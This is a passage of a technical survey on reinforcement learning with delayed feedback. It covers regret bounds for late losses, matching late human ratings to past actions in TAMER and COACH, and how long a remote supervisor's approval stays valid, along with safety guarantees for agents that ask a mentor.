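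In most applications, the learner sees only part of the table, so it must estimate the rest. If it had a 10 percent chance of taking an action in a state, it can count an observed loss ten times, which gives the right average. Delay makes this risky because the policy may have changed by the time the loss arrives. An estimate for an action that used to be rare is very noisy, and the noise does more harm if the action is now common.

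Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, achieved the square-root rate, with their best bound coming from an estimator that corrects for the delay. Their efficient algorithms solve a large optimisation problem over all states at every update. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, correct each state separately, which is cheaper. Their method, DAPO, multiplies the usual estimate by

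$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\max\{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s),\ \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the loss and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy when the loss arrives. If the probability of "left" in some state rose from 0.1 to 0.5 during the delay, the factor is 0.2, so the learner counts the loss twice instead of ten times. This underestimates the loss but makes the estimate much less noisy. If "left" has become less likely, the factor is 1. DAPO's bound was the first with a square-root delay term that doesn't grow with the number of states or actions.

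The main term remained proportional to $S$, while the lower bound has $\sqrt S$. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by delaying feedback on purpose. To weight the loss observed for a state and action, the learner needs the probability $q$ that its policy visits that state and takes that action, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Earlier methods for finite state spaces estimated $q$ from past episodes, and the uncertainty in these estimates produced the extra $\sqrt S$. The new method counts the later episodes until the agent takes the same action in the same state again. If the policy stayed the same, the count would average $1/q$, the weight the learner needs.

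But the policy keeps changing, so the method accepts each later episode with a probability that depends on how likely the old policy was to take the same actions. It accepts half of the episodes on average, and the accepted ones are distributed as if the old policy had produced them. With $q = 0.02$, the average count is 100, and halving it gives the correct weight of 50. Meanwhile, the learner continues to update its policy and treats the unfinished estimate as late feedback. It skips estimates for state-action pairs that it visits too rarely and encourages exploring them instead.

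The table gives the bounds in the notation of Kulkarni and colleagues, who count a state separately for each step at which it can occur. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and terms that grow with neither $K$ nor $D_{\text{tot}}$.

| Result | Regret without delay | Added for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2020 | $S\sqrt A\,K^{2/3}$ | $H^2D_{\text{tot}}^{2/3}$ |
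| Jin and colleagues, 2022 | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | $H(SA)^{1/4}\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2023 | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^3\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026 | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H^3\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$ |

The 2026 bound is the first to match the lower bound in the number of states, actions and episodes and in the total delay at once, but it doesn't match in the episode length. With ten-step episodes, its delay term is 100 times the lower bound. Its main term is smaller than that of Jin and colleagues only if $S$ exceeds $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten-step episodes. Kulkarni and colleagues also cite a 2025 bound by Zierahn and colleagues. Its delay term is already $H\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$, plus a term proportional to the longest delay, but its main term is still proportional to $S$. The 2026 bound is therefore an improvement for problems with many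 states and short episodes, but not necessarily for others.

The table's bounds from 2022 onwards assume that only the losses are late. If the states and actions are late too, the learner doesn't know which parts of the environment it has already explored. Late states and actions can multiply the delay term by $\sqrt S$ in the 2020 paper's bounds for learners that see the whole table of losses. The lower bound stays the same, so it is unclear whether the extra factor is necessary. Kulkarni and colleagues leave late states and actions to future work.

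Results for late losses extend to infinite state spaces. DAPO has a regret bound when the expected total losses are linear in known features, but it needs a simulator, and the bound grows with the 3/4 power of $K$ and $D_{\text{tot}}$. Kulkarni and colleagues reduce the power to 1/2 without a simulator, under the stronger assumption that transitions and losses are both linear in known features.

### Rewards without labels

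Everything so far assumes that the learner knows which round or episode a late result belongs to. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. An online shop, for example, might know its total sales for the day but not which advertisements led to them.

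Delay can still add only a one-off term to the regret, related to the average delay, as long as the learner is given that average or an upper bound on it. When delays are bounded, the worst-case regret matches that of the problem with labels. Otherwise, the regret may include extra logarithmic factors or a term for the variance of the delays.

It helps to play the same action for a long time. If rewards are at most five rounds late and the learner plays one action for 100 rounds, everything that arrives after the fifth round comes from that action. Only a few rewards at the beginning and end of the run are misattributed or missing, and their effect on the average shrinks as the runs get longer. This also shows why the learner needs some idea of the delay, since otherwise it can't tell how long a run has to be. The same approach is harder to apply in an MDP, where a single episode already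 mixes many states and actions. (Late evaluations from people raise a similar matching problem, but people may also judge a whole stretch of behaviour at once.)

### Early signals

Sometimes the learner gets a signal before the final result. For example, a click may precede a purchase, and a check-up may show early whether a treatment is working. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (*Delayed Bandits*, 2023) study when such signals help. In their model, each action immediately produces one of $S$ possible signals, and the loss, which depends on the signal, arrives $d$ rounds later.

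If an adversary can change the losses attached to the signals, the signals don't help, and the worst-case regret stays at about $\sqrt{(A+d)K}$. If each signal has a fixed average loss, the regret falls to about

$$\sqrt{(A+\min\{S,d\})K},$$

even if the link between actions and signals keeps changing. With ten actions, three signals and a delay of 500 rounds, this is about one sixth of the regret without signals. If there are more signals than rounds of delay, they bring no improvement in this worst-case rate.

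For each signal, their algorithm waits for the true losses until it has received at least $d$ of them. From then on, it uses a slightly optimistic estimate of the signal's average loss as soon as the signal appears. The learner's total delay is then at most $2Sd^2$, however many rounds it plays. In the example, the total delay over a million rounds falls from 500 million to at most 1.5 million.

In this model, the loss depends on the action only through the signal. A misleading advertisement may get many clicks but few purchases, so a click on it is worth less than a click on an honest one. A learner that assigns the same value to all clicks would favour the misleading advertisement. Esposito and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case.

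### Two kinds of cost

Late learning data and late observations differ in how they hurt performance and in whether the harm ends. The delay is usually measured in episodes for learning data and in steps for observations.

| | Late observations | Late learning data |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable reward | often permanently lower | unchanged |
| Planning time | apparently exponential in the delay | need not depend on the delay |
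| Regret with random rewards | main term grows by up to $\sqrt{\min(D_{\max},B)}$ | about $H^2SA\,\bar d$ added once |

In the two-state example with a flip probability of 0.1, an agent that sees the state five steps late names it wrongly about 34 percent of the time, so it loses about 336,000 units of reward over a million steps. If the agent instead sees the current state but doesn't know which name belongs to it, and its rewards arrive five steps late, it can be wrong at most six times in each state before the first reward for that state arrives, or 12 times in total.

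Delayed observations and late data also affect learning differently. If the longest observation delay and the branching factor are both 16, an agent may need up to 16 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. When rewards are random, late data add a fixed amount to the total regret, so their contribution to the average regret over $K$ episodes falls in proportion to $1/K$.

Against an adversary, late data continue to cause losses. With a constant delay of $d$ episodes, the lower bound on the added regret over $K$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{dK}$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases. But the bound per episode is of order $H\sqrt{d/K}$, which approaches zero. An agent that observes the state late cannot expect to catch up in this way with one that sees the current state. For a robot with both delays, a faster camera could raise the reward in every later episode, while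 a faster link to the training computer would mainly shorten the time it takes to learn a good policy.

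## Matching late human evaluations to past behaviour

People can train a robot by watching it and pressing "good" or "bad". The robot sees its current state throughout, so this is a case of late learning data. But the presses, like the online shop's daily sales total, come without labels, so the robot has to work out which of its recent actions each press was about.

Suppose the corridor robot acts every 0.25 seconds and its wheels don't slip. It hasn't learned to stop at the dock, so it drives from cell 2 over the dock in cell 4 and into the end wall. The trainer presses "good" for the move onto the dock and "bad" for the move off it, each time half a second after the move ended. At the first press, the robot is already pushing against the wall. If each press were credited to the latest action, both would go to "right in cell 5" and cancel out, and a trainer who pressed only "good" would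 teach the robot to drive into the wall.

### Dividing a press among recent steps

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, applied to fast tasks, divides each press among several steps. It starts from a probability density $f(x)$ over the human delay $x$. If step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

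$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

This is the probability that the press was about step $i$, assuming that every press is about exactly one step.

Let the delay be uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and let the press come at the end of a step. The latest step covers the last 0.25 seconds, of which only 0.05 fall within the possible range, so it gets 0.05/0.6, or 8 percent. The two steps before it lie entirely within the range and get 0.25/0.6, or 42 percent, each. The fourth step back gets the remaining 8 percent. For the robot's drive into the wall, this gives:

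| Step | Action | Share of "good" | Share of "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right in cell 2 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 2 | right in cell 3, onto the dock | +0.42 | −0.08 | +0.33 |
| 3 | right in cell 4, off the dock | +0.42 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 4 | right in cell 5, against the wall | +0.08 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| 5 | right in cell 5, against the wall | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The robot can't tell from the "good" press alone whether the trainer liked the move onto the dock or the move off it. The "bad" press lets the robot distinguish the two, but it needs more presses to learn that leaving the dock is bad.

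*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule of adding up the shares, as in the table. Knox and Stone's own version compares the press with a weighted average of the model's predictions for these steps. The difference matters when the robot repeats an action. If all four steps were "stay on the dock", the weighted average would count one press as full approval of staying, whereas the four separate labels would average only 0.25.

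In both versions, TAMER trains a model to predict the trainer's feedback for each state and action, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. It doesn't update the model when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

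### How quickly people respond

Knox and Stone took their idea of the delay from Hockley (1984), who measured how long people take to answer in search tasks. When people searched a display, adding items shifted the whole distribution of response times, including the fastest answers. When they searched a list in memory, adding items made slow answers more common but barely changed the fastest ones. The delay therefore depends on how hard the judgement is, and a single density for every press can only be an approximation. Hockley's tasks also differ from robot training, because people were answering a set question as soon as possible, not deciding whether a robot deserved praise.

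Knox and Stone rule out delays below 0.2 seconds. Their example density is a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28 and a mean of 0.56 seconds. It puts 16 percent of the probability below 0.2 seconds, so it has to be shifted or cut off there. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) uses the same distribution for spoken feedback, although people may well need longer to speak than to press a key.

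Brain signals could narrow the range. Poole and Lee's review, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), reports that when a person notices an error, the brain's electrical activity shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. These peaks are hard to pick out from everything else the electrodes record.

### Shifting by a fixed number of steps

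*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH, an algorithm that credits each press to what the robot did $d$ steps earlier. In the corridor, $d = 2$ would assign both presses correctly. But if the trainer took 0.25 seconds longer to press, COACH would credit the "good" to the move off the dock.

MacGlashan and colleagues put the human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. For a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, they set $d$ to 6, which is 0.2 seconds, the bottom of that range. A setting this low can work because COACH also has an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of earlier actions that also receive credit. For ordinary presses, the weight shrinks by 5 percent per step, so an action 0.8 seconds old still gets about 40 percent of the weight of one 0.2 seconds old. For a special press worth +4, the weight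 takes almost four minutes to halve. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 credited most of what the robot had done since training began.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks, calling the result Deep COACH. Their agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room in the game Minecraft. Matching feedback to the agent's behaviour one step earlier, or just over a second, worked for these tasks. They say the right shift depends on the trainer and the task.

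A shift counted in steps can't be carried over from one task to another, since six steps of Deep COACH would last more than six seconds. But the difference between 0.2 seconds and one second doesn't show that the Minecraft trainers reacted five times more slowly. One step was the shortest shift available to Deep COACH, and its settings were tuned informally. COACH's slowly fading trace also partly substitutes for a longer shift, whereas Deep COACH's trace loses 65 percent of its weight per step. The trainers were one COACH author and two Deep COACH authors, so these settings suited three experts.

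The length of a Deep COACH step is uncertain. A footnote gives four actions per second, which would make the shift 0.25 seconds, close to COACH's. The longer figure fits the training times better, because 500 steps in 10 to 15 minutes is 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step.

### How much the correction helps

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on a slow task and a fast one. In Tetris, the agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could judge single actions and TAMER didn't have to divide credit among several. Agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. This was far more than earlier learners cleared at that stage, though the best earlier learners eventually cleared hundreds of thousands. In Mountain Car, the agent acted every 150 milliseconds, so TAMER divided credit among recent actions using delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. On average, agents trained by 19 people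 did better than a well-tuned SARSA learner for the first five episodes and about as well afterwards.

TAMER can therefore work when actions are too fast to judge one by one. Knox and Stone didn't report a version that doesn't divide the credit, so it's unclear how much dividing it contributes.

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) compares prompt and delayed feedback in a maze. Adding the feedback to the ordinary reward helped a standard learner when the feedback was prompt, but not when it was late. The most robust method learned a separate model of the feedback alongside the ordinary value estimates. These results show that delay can cancel the benefit of human feedback, but they don't isolate the effect of correcting for the delay.

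Dividing the credit can also do harm. Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, and assumed feedback delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds for Deep TAMER. On the patrol task, the credit from successive presses overlapped, and the Deep TAMER agent got stuck alternating between left and right turns. With one-second steps, 44 percent of the credit from a press goes to the latest step and 56 percent to the one before. If the agent turns left and then right, each turn gets about half the credit from any press meant for the other.

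### Asking the trainer how late the feedback was

Recent work measures or uses the timing of feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies timing and correctness as key influences on the quality of feedback. It compares ratings that people volunteer with ratings that the system requests. When the system requests a rating of a particular action, the answer is already tied to that action, but frequent requests take effort to answer. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a person's corrections to a robot as evidence of what the person wants it to do.

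In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) ask the trainer about the delay instead of assuming one. Their trainers take over the controls of a simulated car when it makes mistakes, rather than pressing buttons. A trainer who takes over just before a crash shows the car how to brake, but not how to avoid getting into danger.

After a takeover, the trainer chooses one of four labels, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (the car has crashed or can't be saved). The method, LfDI, assumes that a trainer steps in once the total error over the last 30 or so steps exceeds a threshold, and it treats the label as that threshold. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must then be worse than any stretch without a takeover at level 3 or below. From many such comparisons, LfDI learns a cost for each state and action and trains the car to avoid high costs, even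 in states without a demonstration.

On a simulated highway, cars trained with LfDI crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs. The rate was 85 percent for HG-DAgger, which only imitates the trainer's actions, and 100 percent for a method that attributes each takeover to the few steps just before it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the trainers' labels with the level they had told the trainers to aim for, LfDI's rate rose to 58 percent.

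They also measured the harm from delay directly, by having a program train a simulated walking robot. With data sets of equal size, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. LfDI scored 3,863 on the late data, but a method that learned from ordinary comparisons of behaviour scored 3,739, and the difference between those two scores is well within the reported spread.

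LfDI's labels record how bad the situation had become, which isn't quite the same as how late the trainer was. A sudden emergency gets a 3 even if the trainer reacts at once. Zhu and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the delay to future work. For button presses, a learner could perhaps try several time shifts and keep the one that makes the presses easiest to predict. Saito and colleagues' program used prediction accuracy in a similar way to handle an unknown control delay. But presses can also be hard to predict because the trainer's standards have changed.

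### Good compared with what?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by itself or relative to how the agent usually behaves. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

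The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the detour. Participants therefore rated the same first step after seeing different behaviour:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups. People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. An old "good" rating can therefore mislead the agent even if the agent matches it to the right action, because the trainer may have meant "better than before".

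COACH models feedback as the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the total expected under the current policy $\pi$. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle one's advantage is about −5.

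The study supports this change of sign better than it supports the formula. Under the formula, another detour has an advantage of zero for a dog that always takes the detour, yet participants rated it −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest ratings after good behaviour, but the mean rating there was milder, though the difference was not significant. People seem to judge partly by the dog's past behaviour and partly by the best route.

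TAMER's model instead assumes that feedback depends only on the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they recommended a learner that can follow a changing target. But following the target can cause errors. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay put when it saw a ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. If the model predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 would lower the estimate for staying, possibly below 3. In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward makes the action more likely.

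Trainers usually give less feedback as training goes on, a pattern Li and colleagues note in several TAMER studies. Either fatigue or rising standards could explain the decline. In the robot tests, COACH learned all five behaviours and TAMER learned three, but the trainer deliberately reduced praise for behaviours the robot had mastered, which suits COACH.

The trainer may also use a press as an ordinary reward. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER then learns a bad policy because it uses only immediate feedback. If the trainer rewards the corridor robot only for being on the dock, a TAMER robot in cell 1 gets no feedback that favours moving towards the dock.

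The policy hardly changes in the second or so that a press takes to arrive, so a trainer's changing standards matter mainly when a learner reuses old feedback. Deep COACH stores each press with the actions before it and trains on them repeatedly, so that it can learn from fewer than a hundred presses. Its updates correct for how much more or less likely each stored action has become, but the press keeps its original sign. If a trainer praised a detour when the agent was still bad, Deep COACH may keep reinforcing the detour after the agent has learned the shortest route.

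## When an answer about an earlier situation still applies

A trainer's "good" for a past action still applies to that action when it arrives late. But a robot's supervisor also answers questions about what it should do next, and the situation may have changed by the time her answer arrives. Even if the robot sees its current surroundings without delay, the supervisor saw only the earlier situation, so she has the same problem as an agent with late observations.

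### What it means for an answer to apply

Suppose a supervisor judged state $s$ and gave the answer $m(s)$, and the agent is now in state $s'$. The answer still applies if $m(s') = m(s)$, meaning that she would give the same answer about the current state. The agent can only estimate how likely this is. If $x$ is its augmented state and $b$ its belief about the current state, the probability is

$$v = \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid x)\,\Pr[m(s') = m(s)].$$

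An agent that sees its current state needs only one term of this sum, but it still has to estimate what the supervisor would say in that state, and it presumably asked the supervisor because it wasn't sure.

Suppose the supervisor always names the best action in the corridor, so her answer changes from "right" to "stay" when the robot reaches the dock in cell 4. She sees the robot in cell 2 and answers "right". If the robot has since attempted one move to the right, it is in cell 2 or 3, and her answer certainly still applies. After two attempts, it applies with probability 0.19, because the robot is on the dock with probability 0.81. After three, the probability is 0.028. The answer stops applying when the robot reaches a cell where the best action is different, so the answer's age alone is not enough to judge whether it still applies.

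An approval can stay valid longer than an instruction. Suppose the supervisor objects only to driving into the end wall. Her approval of "right" then holds in cells 1 to 4, so it certainly still holds after two attempted moves, when the instruction "right" probably doesn't. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, define validity this way for language models that approve or reject the actions of self-adjusting computer systems. An approval is valid if the proposed action is still acceptable when the system carries it out.

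An answer that still applies may be wrong, since a mistaken supervisor could make the same mistake about the current state. An answer expires when it was correct earlier but is wrong now. Refusals can also expire, as when a robot keeps waiting at a road that has since cleared. Shraga and colleagues treat this as a missed opportunity rather than an unsafe approval.

### How different answers age

A delivery robot stops at the edge of a road and sends a picture of it to a remote operator. The road looks empty, and her answer reaches the robot ten seconds after it took the picture. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time, so a car that was out of view may now be at the crossing. What the robot can do with the answer depends on what kind of answer it is:

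| Kind of answer | Example | What must still be true | Use after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act now | "Cross now" | crossing is the best action | dangerous without a new look at the road |
| Approval of a named action | "You may cross" | crossing is acceptable | equally dangerous, but the robot is free to wait |
| Evaluation of a past action | "You were right to stop" | nothing | still true, but no guide to crossing |
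| Conditional rule | "Cross if no car is within 100 metres" | the rule covers everything that matters | safe if the robot can measure the distance |
| Statement of what she wants | "Deliver the parcel, but never make a car brake" | she still wants this | safe if the robot can work out what to do |

Instructions and approvals become outdated as quickly as the traffic changes. A robot that sees a car can decline to use an approval, but it would have to disobey an instruction.

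An evaluation remains valid after the action it concerns is over, but the robot still has to match it to that action. If the robot treated it as permission for the next crossing, it would be applying the operator's judgement to a road the operator hasn't seen.

A rule stays valid longer because the robot checks the rule's condition when it applies the rule. The rule fails if it leaves out something that matters, such as ice on the road. The operator's goal changes even more slowly, perhaps only when the customer cancels the order.

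Answers that apply for longer require more judgment from the robot. If it asked because it can't judge how far away cars are, it can't use the 100-metre rule, and a statement of what the operator wants helps even less. The best answer from a slow supervisor is therefore the most general one that the robot can apply reliably. The supervisor can also attach a condition to an approval, such as "you may cross if the road is still empty". ACDA uses the same idea for motor commands, with tables that have one row of actions for each possible delay.

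### The supervisor as a delayed controller

Suppose the picture takes two seconds to reach the operator, she thinks for six seconds, and her answer takes two seconds to come back. As a controller, she has an observation delay of two seconds and an execution delay of eight. Constant observation and execution delays add up, so her problem is the same as if she saw the road ten seconds late and her answers took effect immediately.

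Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from the time of the observation it was based on. If the robot started counting when the operator sent her answer, it would treat a ten-second-old judgement as two seconds old. They convert the age into time steps by dividing by the length of a step and rounding up. With steps of 0.25 seconds, the operator's answer is 40 steps old.

A second of thinking delays the operator's answer as much as a second of transmission. Liotet proves that longer delays reduce the best total reward a controller can attain. More thinking time is therefore worthwhile only if the improvement in the operator's judgement outweighs the loss from the extra delay.

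For her answer to be correct when the robot uses it, she has to predict where the robot will be by then. Suppose her picture shows the corridor robot in cell 1, and her answer will take effect three steps after the picture was taken. If the robot tries to move right at each of these steps, it will be on the dock with probability 0.73, and she should answer "stay". If it stays in cell 1 while it waits, she should answer "right". The picture is the same in both cases, so she also needs to know the robot's pending actions.

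An ordinary delayed controller knows the pending actions because it chose them, but the supervisor didn't choose them, and even the robot may not have chosen all of them yet when she answers. The robot should therefore send its pending actions with its question, along with its plan for the time until the answer arrives. The simplest plan is to stay put, if that is safe.

An answer chosen with a delay in mind can also arrive too early. If "stay" reaches the moving robot after one step instead of three, the robot will park in cell 1 or 2, short of the dock. The supervisor should therefore state when her answer is meant to apply.

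### An expiry time

How long an approval remains usable depends on how quickly it becomes wrong and how harmful a mistake is. In an illustrative example, an approval is correct for the situation the supervisor judged, but at each later step it becomes wrong with probability 0.02 and never becomes right again. The agent gains 1 if it uses a correct approval, loses 9 if it uses a wrong one, and gets 0 if it doesn't act.

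After $n$ steps, the approval is valid with probability $v = 0.98^n$, and acting on it gains on average

$$v - 9(1-v) = 10v - 9.$$

The average gain is positive only if $v$ is above 0.9. Since $0.98^5 \approx 0.904$ and $0.98^6 \approx 0.886$, the agent should use the approval for at most five steps. The average gain falls from 1 for a fresh approval to 0.41 after three steps and 0.04 after five.

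If a wrong use loses $C$ instead of 9, $v$ must exceed $C/(1+C)$. With the same 2 percent chance per step, this gives:

| Loss from a wrong use | Validity must exceed | Oldest usable approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 34 steps |
| 4 | 0.80 | 11 steps |
| 9 | 0.90 | 5 steps |
| 99 | 0.99 | only a fresh one |

The approval remains more likely right than wrong for 34 steps, but that justifies acting on it only if the loss from a mistake is no larger than the gain from a success.

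If the supervisor's answers always take ten steps and a mistake carries a penalty of 9, every approval has expired by the time it arrives. Asking again doesn't help, because the next answer will be just as old. The agent needs a faster supervisor, a rule it can apply itself, or an action that does less harm if it goes wrong.

The supervisor's own mistakes also reduce how long the agent can rely on an approval. If only 95 percent of her approvals are correct when she gives them, the condition becomes $0.95 \times 0.98^n > 0.9$, and the limit falls from five steps to two. If only 90 percent are correct, the agent should never act on her approvals.

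The calculation also assumes that there is no penalty for not acting. If waiting loses 1, perhaps because the robot is blocking a cycle path, acting is better than waiting as long as $v$ is above 0.8, and the limit rises to 11 steps. Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing, or holding the previous action, is not inherently safe, so an expiry time needs a fallback that suits the situation.

### Where the calculation fails

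The constant 2 percent does not account for what the agent does while it waits. In the corridor, nothing changes unless the robot moves. The instruction "right" for cell 2 remains correct indefinitely if the robot stays there, but probably fails after two moves. An agent can therefore choose actions that keep an answer valid. For example, a robot waiting for permission to cross a road can avoid rolling along it to a bend.

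Waiting can also change how others behave. Drivers may stop for a robot that stands at the crossing, which makes crossing later safer. Data from robots that crossed immediately would not show this. The measurements by Shraga and colleagues have the same limitation. The researchers check each action against situations recorded later, but do not reconstruct what would have happened if the system had delayed the action.

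The calculation also fails when changes come at particular times. Suppose a pedestrian light stays green for exactly 50 steps. An approval given at a random green step has a 2 percent chance of expiring at the next step, as in the example. But an approval from the first green step will hold for another 49 steps, while one from the last expires at the next step. A robot that can see a countdown should use it instead of the 2 percent average.

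For dangers that approach gradually, Shraga and colleagues describe a bound that needs no probabilities. If a measured quantity is a distance $M$ from its limit and changes by at most $b$ per step, the approval holds for at least $M/b$ steps. Suppose crossing is safe while no car is within 100 metres, and the nearest car in the operator's picture is 240 metres away. If the car travels at no more than 14 metres per second, it takes at least ten seconds to come within 100 metres, so permission that arrives within ten seconds of the picture still applies.

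A car that pulls out of a driveway 30 metres away breaks this bound, because the distance to the nearest car drops at once. The largest possible change is also often unknown. Recent changes don't give a reliable estimate of it, since the road may have been quiet until the car appeared.

In familiar surroundings, the assumption that worries me least is that the agent knows the rate of change at all, but this assumption is the most likely to fail when it matters.

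Agents ask about situations they don't understand, which are also the ones where their estimates are least reliable. Suppose approvals expire at a rate of 1.6 percent per step in the familiar 95 percent of situations and 10 percent per step in the rest, for an overall average of about 2 percent. If the agent asks only in unfamiliar situations but uses the five-step limit, a five-step-old approval is still valid with probability 0.59, and acting on it loses 3.1 on average. The agent should estimate the rate from the situations in which it asked, although it may have few of them.

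### Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor

Several theories show how an agent can learn safely by asking a *mentor*, a person or program whose choices it can rely on. They address a problem that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. A mentor can tell it before it chooses, but if the answer comes one step later, the agent may already have taken the action that leads to low reward forever.

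In all four works discussed here, the mentor can respond to the current situation before the environment moves on. None gives a guarantee for late answers, though other work may.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can delegate single actions to an advisor, who acts on the current state in the same round. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap (a situation with a permanent loss of value) and must have some minimum chance of taking the best action. If there are finitely many states and possible environments, the agent's regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

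The condition on the advisor applies to each state separately. An action that is safe in the state she saw may lead into a trap if the state has changed by the time the action takes effect, so a late advisor can violate the condition even if her judgement is perfect. The agent also uses her actions to learn which ones are safe. If it matches a late action to the wrong state, it may later repeat that action there on its own.

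Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that considers many possible models of the world and chooses the plan with the best worst case among the likeliest ones. It sometimes lets a mentor choose instead, with a probability that approaches zero. They prove that, for a broad class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause one that has not happened before unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it.

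This exception is harmless if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters. But when answers arrive late, even a trustworthy mentor might choose an action that was safe in the earlier situation but causes a disaster now, and the theorem would permit this. A related result, that the agent probably never does anything the mentor would never do, assumes that the mentor chooses based on the full history up to the present. A choice based on an older history may be one the mentor would never make now.

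Cohen and Hutter allow almost any mentor policy, so one could treat a mentor with a constant delay as one who answers immediately but ignores the last few steps. Their agent would then eventually do at least as well as this outdated mentor, but that doesn't make it safe if outdated choices are dangerous. Cohen and Hutter also point out that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took in a state may no longer be safe there. In such an environment, an old answer may not apply even when the agent returns to the situation it asked about.

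Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, come closest to a rule for reusing answers. Their agent asks when its current situation is too far from those it has asked about before. They assume *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's answer for $s$ in another situation $s'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most

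$$L\,\lVert s' - s \rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant and the last factor is the distance between the two situations. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable without catastrophes, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, and so does the rate at which it asks.

The same assumption also gives a bound for late answers, though the paper doesn't use it this way. If the situation moves by at most $b$ per step, an answer that is $d$ steps old adds at most $Lbd$ to the risk at the step where the agent uses it. The measure of distance must reflect danger. When a light turns from green to red, only a few pixels change, but the two situations must count as far apart.

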